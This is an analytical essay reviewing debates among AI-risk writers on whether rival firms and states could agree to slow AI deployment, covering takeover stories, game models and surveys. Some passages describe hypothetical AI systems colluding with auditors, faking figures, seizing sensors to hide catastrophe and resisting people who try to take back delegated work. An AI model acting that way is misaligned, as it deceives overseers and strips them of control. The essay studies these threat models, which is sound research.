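Christiano asked Critch to name the advantage that ruthless organisations would have. He suggested three candidates: misaligned machines might be easier to build, power-seekers might save more, or a habitable environment might become very expensive to preserve. He did not think any of them was Critch's view.

Critch answered with his example of two cultures, one of which has a subculture that comes to value efficiency over human survival. Christiano replied that this did not explain why the subculture would win. He argued that people who want everyone to flourish can also invest to gain influence, and that they could pay for a rapid rise in everyone's quality of life with a small part of their initial resources.

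According to Critch, people who want influence will often find it easiest to invest in the power-seekers' companies or copy them, so the number of such companies grows. Their shared aim gives these companies many chances to work together, and they also have a reason to deceive everyone else about where this is heading. Christiano accepted that the subculture would have an advantage once others were copying it, but he wanted to know why it had been worth copying in the first place.

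Critch answered partly with Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all want the same thing coordinate better than groups with mixed values. In the Production Web as Critch intends it, the parts of each culture that maximise production cooperate so well with one another that they overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano thought this was inconsistent with the story, in which firms compete for profit and make no sacrifices for a common cause.

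He asked for a concrete example. If the United States and China both have widget industries, Critch's argument requires those industries to cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. But an American firm that shared its methods freely with Chinese firms would lose ground to American firms that charged for theirs. Charging would also benefit the United States, so the firm has no special reason to be more generous than its government. Similarly, Christiano expected a monopoly to charge other companies in the web the price that maximized its profit. Companies that wanted to share infrastructure would face the same bargaining problem as anyone else.

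Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but governments can make the same kind of deal, for example by cutting tariffs, so it does not explain why the industries would succeed where their governments fail. Critch also argued that the parts of a company that become good at bargaining are selected for speed and simplicity, and so care less about human existence than the company as a whole. In his account, these parts gradually take over the company through moves that each look good for it. This is a possible mechanism, but he gave no actual case of it. He ended by saying he would try to turn the main confusions into a new post.

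### Shulman's few powerful states

Shulman thought Critch had overlooked governments. He put annual output at more than $20 trillion for the United States, more than $40 trillion for the United States with its NATO allies and Japan, and more than $14 trillion for China, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. On those figures, the US-led bloc and China together produced about 42% of the world's output. The true concentration was higher, because his world total seems to adjust for lower prices in poorer countries while the other figures do not. At market exchange rates, the world produced roughly $85 trillion in 2020, which puts their share above 60%. AI and computing were more concentrated still, with only a couple of leading chip companies.

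Shulman wrote that the major powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If intent alignment works well enough that a government's own AI does not lie about a coming extermination, highly capable AI advisers will warn leaders that they and everyone else will die. Within a country, these advisers would help the government stop an AI company or its products from overthrowing it. Internationally, the major powers are few enough to bargain with one another. They could accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller countries, and that lead would let them force a slowdown or take other measures.

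This is the most detailed case in the exchange that competitors could agree. It covers several things an agreement needs: advisers who would reveal the shared loss in time, a small number of parties, and a penalty each could bear. But Shulman did not explain how the United States and China would check on each other. Together they could force smaller countries to comply, but neither could easily force the other. Honest advisers might also help with verification, for example if each side let the other's AI inspect its data centres, but that AI would then see the kind of military secrets that have made states refuse inspections in the past.

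Shulman wrote that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably would not. His argument would also weaken if AI allowed small firms or countries to match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. If alignment was poor, he thought competition would be the main reason people gave inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk.

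Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up human control. Shulman did not answer with a percentage. Elsewhere in the thread, Critch observed that beliefs about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, each side would rather hold back if the other does, but a government that is sure its rival will race also races, and the rival may then respond by racing too. A confident forecast that states cannot agree could therefore make agreement less likely.

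Critch offered the subculture, which grows too gradually to prompt negotiations, as an alternative to Shulman's account of leaders who coordinate in time. This is a good reply if people have to notice the trend themselves, but it is weaker if they have Shulman's AI advisers, who would be better than people at seeing where small changes lead. Critch says the subculture's technology is aligned with the subculture, so its machines might have no reason to warn anyone. But the leaders would have machines too, and Critch would have to explain why those machines didn't warn them or why the leaders ignored the warnings.

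### Honest advisers who are wrong

Another commenter tried to show that honest advisers would not be enough, using a new version of Flash War, Critch's story of a sudden war between automated weapons systems. In this version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems commit themselves to immediate retaliation, tell the leaders they have done so, and persuade them, sincerely, that the strategy is the best available and will not end in catastrophe. Something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to step in. The systems are trying to do what their leaders want throughout, and the leaders never knowingly take a huge risk.

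Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the danger. Bargaining might still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but the AI advisers should usually have given a realistic estimate of that risk beforehand.

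The commenter was less sure. Leaders who see that a system outperforms people in many fields may conclude that it must do so in this one too, and competition may hurry them into using it before anyone has tested it properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not want to during a war, for fear that slower human decisions would put them at a decisive disadvantage. The commenter also suggested that leaders might judge their systems correctly only because researchers had already studied how AI systems handle conflict and developed ways to test them.

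This is the thread's best example of a disaster in which no machine has bad intentions. It shows that intent alignment may not be enough to prevent disaster, because a system can pursue its leaders' goals and still be wrong about how to achieve them. It does not show that competition alone is enough to cause one, because the disaster also requires systems that can run a war but misjudge whether one will start, and leaders who cannot tell that the systems are wrong. An agreement to test such systems before putting them in charge of weapons would address that problem directly, and each government would have its own reasons to want the tests.

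### Rohin Shah's judgement

In his *Alignment Newsletter* of 14 April 2021, Rohin Shah summarised Critch's stories alongside Christiano's new one. He found them quite similar and thought each reasonably described a plausible way to fail. Critch presented the failure mainly as a lack of coordination, and Christiano presented it mainly as a lack of intent alignment. Shah thought the stories would no longer be very plausible if either problem were removed or made significantly less bad. Critch replied that he agreed.

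That is a considerable concession, because it means that competition alone does not produce the Production Web. Critch had already told Christiano that he did not think cooperation itself was the problem. The closest view he held was that the problem is a failure "to cooperate on alignment", and that people need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. But his agreement with Shah does not settle the earlier dispute. If small departures from alignment add up to extinction, as Critch believes, engineers have to remove nearly all of them before the story becomes implausible. Christiano would require only that the machines keep trying to help their owners when nobody is looking.

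Shah's judgement covers the Production Web and Christiano's story, but it fits the commenter's version of Flash War less well, because the machines in that version are already trying to help and the leaders would also need competent advice.

The two remedies also differ in how long people would have to maintain them. A cheap and reliable way to align AI systems would solve the problem for every company that used it. Without one, an agreement would have to hold for as long as companies ran misaligned systems, and an agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. One commenter called this approach safety through constant vigilance, with institutions that reduce competitive pressure and watch the machines closely. By this commenter's account, Christiano thought fixing the original misalignment was basically always easier, while Critch thought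 better institutions were sometimes the more realistic option.

Much of the argument was about which problem new researchers should choose. Critch expected the technology companies to work hard on alignment for commercial reasons, so he wanted newcomers to study bargaining and governance. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, that a research field cannot grow very quickly, and that companies would often be satisfied with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but he thought it mattered more which topic interested them.

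Christiano's last point is close to Critch's view of when companies deploy a system. Both expected the market to accept too low a standard, but they disagreed about how better alignment research would change when companies deploy. Critch doubted that they could settle this in a comment thread, especially since non-disclosure agreements cover much of the information about companies' policies, plans and standards.

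## April to December 2021: Writers vary the assumption and survey researchers

Shah thought the disaster required both poor alignment and poor coordination, which implies that a story in which people coordinate well should end better. Christiano came close to writing such a story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He says society handles AI more competently in it than he expects, yet people still end up dead or completely powerless. He also made alignment somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points, so it is not his forecast.

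The word "outer" in the title means that the fault lies in the goal the AI systems are trained for. People reward whatever looks good when they check the results, and the systems learn exactly that goal.

### What people in the story agree on

AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons, and people soon understand so little of this work that they can only judge the results. Early on, one AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Engineers fix these faults by penalising systems when their fraud is later discovered, and they add sensors and auditors to make further fraud harder to hide.

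Drones cause more serious trouble because they could steal, kidnap and extort, and nobody can trace them to an owner. Governments respond with cameras, detailed records and inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone, until somebody is liable for any damage a drone does. States also sign treaties against some of the worst offences. Few people understand how the rules or the treaties work, but they can see that nobody is dying.

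Christiano writes that the drone rules do not significantly reduce American competitiveness, and that officials can tell in advance which proposals would and strongly prefer those that would not. In terms of the two-firm game, such rules carry no significant competitive penalty, so a government can adopt them even if it does not trust its rivals. He does not say how the treaties affect competitiveness. He therefore credits society mostly with skill at repairing faults and passing regulations that barely affect competitiveness, which is much easier than persuading a rival to give something up.

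### The halt that nobody proposes

Early in the boom, American defence officials make keeping pace with China their top priority, because falling even a few years behind could make the country irrelevant. Later, many people are frightened, and they still understand enough to shut the new factories down or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China did not stop too.

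Christiano repeats his March 2019 claim about states that slow down, but now names China as the rival whose agreement would remove the obstacle. Nobody in the story approaches China, and he doesn't explain why. People do have reasons to delay, since they are getting beautiful homes and excellent products and cannot say what the harm is.

The forecasts worsen the problem because they are accurate only about what people can check afterwards. A military defeat would be visible, so the systems predict it well. The final catastrophe would never appear in any report, because the machines seize or destroy the sensors, so the forecasts omit it. Leaders therefore see the whole competitive penalty for slowing down and none of the shared loss, so they face a prisoner's dilemma even though the real stakes would make it an assurance game. Shulman's argument that AI advisers would warn governments in time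 depends on advisers that report what people cannot check.

Christiano left such an agreement out of the story, but his comments show that he thought one was possible. A reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt and AI-designed systems to enforce it, and asked whether anything made this infeasible. Christiano replied that he did not think it was infeasible and that it might be the easiest way to avoid this failure, though he was not focusing on it himself. He also told Critch that people could have escaped the ending in many ways, including building aligned systems, foreseeing the outcome and making deals to avoid it, or having a competent world government.

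### What a halt would gain, and when it would come too late

A halt would mainly give people time. Christiano thinks the story would be much scarier if AI progressed much faster, and significantly less scary if it progressed much more slowly, because people would have longer to solve the problems. In the story, the world takes about three years to go from somewhat strange to unrecognisable, and his own guess is between three and thirty years. He says the speed depends partly on regulation, including whether competition between the United States and China leads to very fast adoption. If a deal between the two countries could turn three years into thirty, it would change the story more than all the cameras and audits do.

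But time helps only if somebody uses it to solve alignment, and Christiano sees a reasonable chance that alignment isn't very tractable. In that case, a halt would have to last indefinitely, or people would have to find another way to keep control.

The parties also have to act while they can still check one another. By the end of the story, people can find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system, which has learned to prevent reports of trouble. A treaty signed then would rely on AI inspectors with the same fault as the systems they inspect.

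Warnings lose their value in a similar way. For a time, AI watchdogs explain real dangers and people act on them. Later the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and nobody can tell the true ones from the false. Suppose one factory in twenty is dangerous and a watchdog flags 90% of the dangerous ones. If it also flags 10% of the harmless ones, an alarm raises the chance that a factory is dangerous from 5% to about 32%. If it flags 90% of the harmless ones, the chance stays at 5%, so the alarm gives a government no new evidence to use in a negotiation.

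Christiano ends with a list of ways to vary the story. AI systems might have some unrelated goal and do well in training only to gain power they can use later, in which case failure would usually come earlier. AI assistants might make alignment research go better. He also doubts that society would be even as competent and unified as it is in the story, and imagines versions in which people yell at each other while AI systems commit fraud, until civilisation can no longer correct the damage. In none of the listed variations do the leading states agree to stop.

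### Slow disasters need a longer failure to respond

*How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?* (Martin and Clarke, 2021) introduced a pair of posts that treat the strength of competitive pressure as an assumption writers can vary. The posts compare seven stories, including Christiano's and Critch's. Sammy Martin wrote the post that examines the assumptions in detail, with help from Sam Clarke, who had earlier analysed how the scenario in Part I of Christiano's 2019 post could become permanent.

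In the fastest stories, one AI system becomes overwhelmingly capable soon after it is built. One terrible mistake by one company is enough, because nobody has time to respond. A race may explain why the company was careless, but once the system is loose, it hardly matters whether rivals could have reached an agreement. In the slow stories, AI systems misbehave for years while people watch, so the writer has to explain why many firms and states keep deploying them. Martin describes this as replacing the sudden leap in technology with assumptions about society.

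The table gives the comparison for the stories that matter most here.

| Story | Warnings people get | Competitive pressure it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single system rapidly takes over | None in time to act | Little, once the system is loose |
| Critch's Production Web 1d | Few, within months | Enough for the first release, after which speed and benefits deter governments |
| Christiano's Part I, 2019 | Few visible disasters | Fairly strong |
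| Christiano's story of April 2021 | Many small failures, each repaired | Disputed |
| Critch's slower Production Web stories | Obvious signs over several years | Very strong |
| Christiano's Part II, 2019 | Increasingly serious disasters | Strong enough to outlast the disasters |

The entry for April 2021 is disputed because the two posts draw opposite conclusions about how much pressure people in that story are under compared with Part I. According to one post, the pressure must be higher because people receive more warnings and still don't stop. According to the other, it must be lower because they put more effort into repairs. Both inferences are fair. Christiano never says how strong the pressure is, so readers have to infer it from the ending. They can't then use the pressure as a reason to expect that ending.

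Martin adds that a story is less plausible if it needs many separate decisions to go wrong. Suppose governments must mishandle five warnings, with an 80% chance of mishandling each. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five go wrong is about 33%. If a single cause, such as military rivalry, determines all five, the chance stays at 80%. Critch claims that the process survives changes in who does what, which amounts to claiming that the failures share a cause. Slow stories are therefore much more believable to someone who thinks rivalry is constant and intense than to someone who thinks governments get a fresh chance with each warning.

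Martin's reasons for expecting strong pressure largely match the mechanisms Clarke had described in 2020, such as short-term incentives, lobbying and real ambiguity about the harm. Martin adds that if investors recognise the value of advanced AI early, its developers become rich before their systems have done much in the world. The developers could then pay to weaken regulation before anyone has seen the damage it is meant to prevent.

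### When repairs make an agreement less likely

Warning shots depend on how far engineers can fix misbehaviour case by case, which Martin and Clarke call "hackability". If fixes keep working up to the most capable AI systems, no disaster follows. If fixes hardly ever work, early accidents multiply, and people may become alarmed enough to slow down. Martin thinks the danger is greatest in between, where fixes work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. Successful fixes make people confident enough to delegate more, and they remove warnings, as Christiano had pointed out in 2019.

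Christiano's April story is set in this middle range, which helps explain how a competent society can still fail. Martin and Clarke suggest that a less competent response could lead to an escalating series of disasters and then, with luck, to an international moratorium.

Disasters could also have the opposite effect. Clarke and Martin discuss the possibility that AI advisers mislead politicians or autonomous weapons malfunction, and that people then trust one another and their institutions less. After such failures, governments might be more willing to sign a treaty but less able to carry it out. To show that this is more than a possibility, a writer would have to say which disasters discredit the technology and which discredit the governments supposed to control it.

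### Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

Martin gives two historical comparisons, one suggesting that firms and states would keep deploying a technology after repeated signs of danger, and the other suggesting that they would not.

The hopeful comparison is to nuclear war. Martin writes that imagining rivals deploying AI through a series of worsening disasters is like imagining that the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage, and destroyed the world in the 1950s. Richard Ngo had similarly argued that a slow-moving catastrophe of unprecedented harm should attract unprecedented support for stopping it. The comparison holds only if people have already seen a smaller version of the disaster, the harm follows quickly from the decision to deploy, and leaders are sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic.

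Climate change is the discouraging comparison. In the unrealistic version of its history, the whole world stopped burning additional fossil fuels in the 1960s, at the first plausible evidence of harm. Joe Carlsmith, whom Martin quotes, notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, that the issue reached high levels of government in the late 1960s and that a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. AI would resemble climate change if the profits came well before the damage and most of the damage fell on people who didn't profit.

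The two-firm game shows why the delay matters. A shared loss of 3 was enough to make a firm hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. If the loss arrives four rounds later, and the firm weights each round at 0.9 times the one before, the loss counts for only about 1.97. That is just below the threshold of 2, so the firm delegates even if it is certain that its rival will not. The delay puts the firms back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger is as large as before.

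Martin does not choose between the climate and nuclear comparisons. Part I of Christiano's 2019 post is closer to climate change, because people grow richer while the harm builds up unseen. In Part II, the danger is more visible, like the danger that restrained the nuclear powers. But those powers kept building weapons and refrained only from using them, since a missile can deter an enemy without being launched. Most AI systems bring their owners little benefit until they are used. An agreement to limit delegation would therefore require firms and states to give up everyday benefits, as an agreement on fossil fuels does, and nuclear restraint gives less reason to expect that they would agree.

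### What 75 researchers thought most likely

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reported what specialists thought of some of these stories. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably drastic and permanent loss, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

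The survey's five scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, the two parts of Christiano's 2019 post, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Critch's stories and Christiano's second story did not exist yet, so the survey could not include them by name. The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

Researchers disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 if the researchers had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Most researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale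 from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

The survey provides very little evidence about whether these researchers expected competitors to agree. Every question assumed that a catastrophe had happened, which excluded worlds where an agreement prevented one. A researcher who thinks governments will almost certainly cooperate might put the total risk at 1%, and one who thinks they never will might put it at 50%. If both assign 20% of that risk to war, they give the same answer, although the first sees a 0.2% chance of such a war and the second a 10% chance. The description of Part I also didn't mention competition, so a researcher could find it likely because rivals would not slow down, or because nobody would notice that anything was wrong. The authors confirmed in the discussion that they had not intended to find out what people thought of interventions.

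War is the scenario that most clearly involves a failure between states, but the survey's wording left it unclear which wars counted. The survey included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time.

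Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post of August 2021, gives further results from the authors' unpublished paper. The median researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and at about 25% if people made no directed effort to prevent it. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The typical respondent therefore expected deliberate effort to reduce the risk considerably, but "effort" could mean a treaty or a better training method. People who worked in policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse than technical researchers (roughly 15% versus 10%). They may understand governments better, or may have chosen policy work because they already had those worries.

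### Why delegation is hard to reverse

In December 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Christiano why people could not take back the work they had delegated to AI systems. Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center, answered that people would have nobody comparably efficient to hand the work to, so opting out "might be a very hard coordination problem". They might also be unsure whether things were going badly until the AI systems were strong enough to stop them from taking the work back. He imagined 10 billion people living with 100 billion AI systems that were about as capable as humans and ran most of the important armies. By then almost everyone doing any work, in a loose sense of "everyone" that includes AI systems, would oppose a reversal.

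An agreement could help with his first reason, because a country that gave up AI together with its rivals would be poorer but no weaker than those rivals. It would not help with the second once the machines could resist. Still, he usually pictured failure without a violent struggle. He expected people to make little effort to resist, and compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions somehow never lead to anything.

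Filan also asked why people would not correct the problem earlier. Christiano compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fakes a week's figures, the manager can start judging results over a month, and later over several years. Each extension fixes every problem seen so far, but the remaining danger is always one nobody has encountered before, such as all the systems deceiving their managers at once in a way the managers can never undo.

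This leaves worried people with nothing specific to ask for. Christiano thought that if they could point to a definite remedy, there was a reasonably good chance society would adopt it. If they could say only that firms should be scared and perhaps stop what they were doing, he expected each firm to answer that somebody else would do it even worse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made agreed lines a condition for international norms, and Christiano's answer suggests why those lines would be hard to draw before a disaster.

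He then described how competition favours the firms that take the risk. Suppose an AI system produces valuable plans, some of which may lead to catastrophe, and nobody can tell which. A cautious firm that ignores the plans leaves money for its competitors. Firms that accept some chance of doom each year do better and end up steering the world. With ten such firms, each adding a 1% risk a year, the total annual risk is about 9.6%. If one firm withdraws, the total falls only to about 8.6%, so that firm gives up its profits for very little safety.

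This position sounds closer to Critch's than Christiano's did in April, when he argued that ruthless organisations would win only very slowly. It is consistent with that argument, which was about what organisations give up by being generous to people when machines are aligned. Here the machines are misaligned, and competition can be quick and deadly because the dangerous systems are also the profitable ones.

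The COVID-19 pandemic had made him more pessimistic. He put the world's response at about the 25th percentile of what he had expected, and he now gave less weight to arguments that begin by asking why people wouldn't "just" take some obvious step. He was still unsure whether societies had hidden reserves of competence for a real emergency, and he repeated a friend's remark that everyone took from the pandemic the lesson they already believed. The pandemic is also an imperfect test of whether rivals can agree, because a country that controlled the virus protected its own people whatever its neighbours did. Many governments failed even though controlling it was in their own interest. An AI treaty would require governments to act competently in their own interest and also to trust one another.

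## 2022 to 2026: Later writers argue for and against the possibility of restraint

Christiano and Critch left a general agreement to slow down out of their stories without arguing that one was impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected to the same habit among people who worry about AI. She had seen them work for years on designing a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismiss slowing down as unrealistic because it would require coordinating too many people. She thought they were less ambitious about coordination than about technical work. It was far from obvious to her that restraining AI would be much harder than building a safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone built a dangerous one.

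She uses "slowing down" broadly to include cutting funding for AI in general, moving researchers from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. A funder or a government could do some of this alone.

### Technologies that people held back

As evidence, Grace lists valuable technologies that people developed much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and later ruled out certain experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though they have no explicit agreement and Grace thinks these technologies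 would make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

Some technologies are developed late even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, and that writers on AI tend to treat any pressure as if it were unlimited. That is a fair criticism of Critch's Production Web, in which cautious firms lose customers to faster ones at a rate he never estimates.

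Most of these examples involve little rivalry, however. A country that delays a vaccine trial may lose lives, but it doesn't give a rival an advantage. Genetic modification is a closer parallel, but any benefit would take about twenty years to appear, as the children grew up, whereas a firm that automates its management can gain within months.

Grace also points out that people often coordinate without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because everyone knows it is a bad idea. People avoid Victorian dress because nobody else wears it, and they follow some rules of public speech for fear of being shamed. If building AI were bad for whoever built it, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop them. This argument applies better to a machine that kills its makers immediately than to delegation, because in Critch's story each board gains from its own small loss of control and is harmed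 mainly by the other boards' loss of control.

### When competitors are in an arms race

Grace's second argument is that people call the situation an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her simplest game, a player loses 1 by building, and a player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. Each does best by building, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. A player who builds alone now expects to lose 1, and two who both build expect to lose 6 each. If neither builds, neither loses anything. Each should therefore copy the other, which makes this version an assurance game.

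Her game can be solved for any chance of disaster, *p*. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best response to a rival that holds back | Best response to a rival that builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
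| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of research. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, ten times the loss from being beaten by the rival, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a player who sees the rival building faces the same disaster either way. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. At 10%, a player should match a rival's restraint if extinction is more than eight times as bad as defeat, and at 5% if it is more than seventeen times as bad. Many people would accept both comparisons. Yet almost nobody is worried enough to hold back against a rival who is certain to build, so each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

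Fudenberg and Koh's model has three similar ranges, but unlike Grace's game, it also includes how quickly rivals notice a breach.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A player who does the same has a 50% chance of finishing first, while one who works only on safety has no chance. She finds that working only on safety is still better, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival and cuts the risk from the rival's system roughly in half. This depends on the rival using the research, which a secretive or overconfident rival might not do. She doesn't think the models are very good, and claims only that they leave it unclear whether to speed up or slow down.

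### Objections that slowing down would fail

Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation of AI research to fail because everyone likes science that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that AI researchers would come to see people who work on safety as enemies. The examples on Grace's list count against the first point, since governments have slowed progress in medicine and energy. Against the second, she notes that many AI researchers already consider the technology dangerous and may welcome more caution.

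Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a harder problem in posts that Grace also cites. He thought that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because suitable chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. Restraint by the leaders would therefore only postpone the disaster. Grace replies that even a short delay is valuable. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years to do something useful, and public opinion or relations between governments may change in that time, as opinion did in February 2020. How much a delay helps depends on whether it makes the next one easier. If each year of restraint persuades more governments to join, two years may become ten, but if computers keep getting cheaper, more parties will also have to sign.

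Other critics worried that computing power would accumulate during a pause, causing AI to advance suddenly once the pause ended. Grace had considered a similar argument, that going faster now makes later progress smoother, and was unsure whether it was right.

Grace guessed, on what she admits is little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. Two of those leaders, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, have since said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, but they had no way to rely on the others to do so. Grace gives evidence that people can recognise the danger, and she models the downsides of restraint, but she says very little about how rivals would check on one another.

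### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Grace assumes that people who recognise the danger can still do something about it through their jobs, votes and opinions. A 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a reason to expect this ability to decline. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. As AI systems take over that work, these institutions have less reason to serve people.

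According to the paper, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, instead of its citizens' labour, would have little incentive to make sure they are represented. It adds that AI may give the state unprecedented influence over what its citizens believe and do, which could make it harder for them to organise.

If a government gets half its revenue from taxing wages, a strike by a fifth of all workers cuts its income by 10%. If it gets only 5% from wages, the same strike cuts its income by 1%, and AI systems may take over the strikers' jobs the same day.

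Christiano and Critch mostly treated the ability to reach agreements as fixed, and possibly too weak. In 2020, Clarke came closer to Kulveit's argument by warning that people could lose the skills to manage without AI and that AI systems might resist reform. Kulveit and colleagues add that the institutions through which people would demand an agreement may stop responding to them, even if no AI system is trying to seize power. If they are right, the public will lose bargaining power while it waits for clearer evidence.

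The argument is stronger about what citizens can demand than about what governments can negotiate. Rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend little on taxes, show how a government can neglect its public. But an unrepresentative government can still negotiate limits with a rival, as the Soviet Union did in the ABM Treaty. Leaders who no longer needed their citizens might still agree to limit AI if it threatened the leaders themselves.

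Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, and that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be sufficient. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Successful restraint would interrupt that progress, and mass unemployment or political unrest might too, if either cut investment or brought a hostile government to office. A writer who expects disempowerment to be gradual therefore has to explain why such disruptions would not slow AI progress.

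### Why the people in charge would give up control

The most detailed objection is in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes whose author accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People who own companies and land would still receive income from them after wages disappeared. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The same owners would also choose which films, news and advice to pay for, which would limit how hostile to people a culture could become.

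The author then asks how the process would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies. A few dozen people control the leading states and companies. If alignment works, they can have truthful AI advisers that warn them of what is coming. They deal with one another repeatedly, so cooperation can be stable, and AI can help them negotiate. The author estimates that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

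Shulman made much the same case against Critch in 2021, and neither he nor the notes explain how Washington would verify what Beijing's systems were doing. The notes also propose leaving much of the problem until it appears, because people would have time to understand a gradual danger and better AI to help them. That advice depends on institutions staying responsive in the meantime, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. Waiting may be reasonable for the few dozen people at the top, but by the time the danger was clear, the government might be able to ignore everyone else's objections without consequence.

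Later, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to build the strongest version of the opposing case, which turns out to be more convincing than expected. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies exist, hundreds of firms adapt their models, and the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East have separate systems. The AI systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Firms and individuals gain an advantage by giving them more freedom, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Some say that the distant future does not matter, others that an AI system's own projects are as worthwhile as human ones. Most customers prefer AI that plays down the danger, and dismiss rigorous studies showing that their own AI does this. People who want the truth can buy a truthful system, but they start fewer companies and their share of wealth shrinks.

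This version changes two of the objection's assumptions. There are many parties instead of a few, and they avoid learning about the shared loss even though accurate advice is for sale. This version also explains why leaders with honest advisers might ignore them, which Shulman's 2021 argument left open. The author offers no evidence that people would choose comforting advice on this scale.

One participant in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* raises a related objection, arguing that corrigibility, meaning roughly that an AI system lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would keep delegation reversible for longer, but people would still have to want to reverse it, and a firm that did so alone would be at a competitive disadvantage.

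### Failure to agree as a stated premise

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who also co-wrote *Against Racing to AGI*, makes the lack of an agreement to slow down an explicit part of its argument. The paper defends four premises for the conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One is that people will build AI capable of this if they can, because of incentives and coordination problems. Another is that aligning such a system appears to be a hard technical problem.

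The premise requires only that somebody builds the system before 2100, so an agreement that lasted thirty years and then collapsed would leave it true. But those thirty years would give researchers longer to solve the alignment problem, which might make the premise about alignment false. Someone who accepts that coordination will eventually fail can therefore still reject the conclusion.

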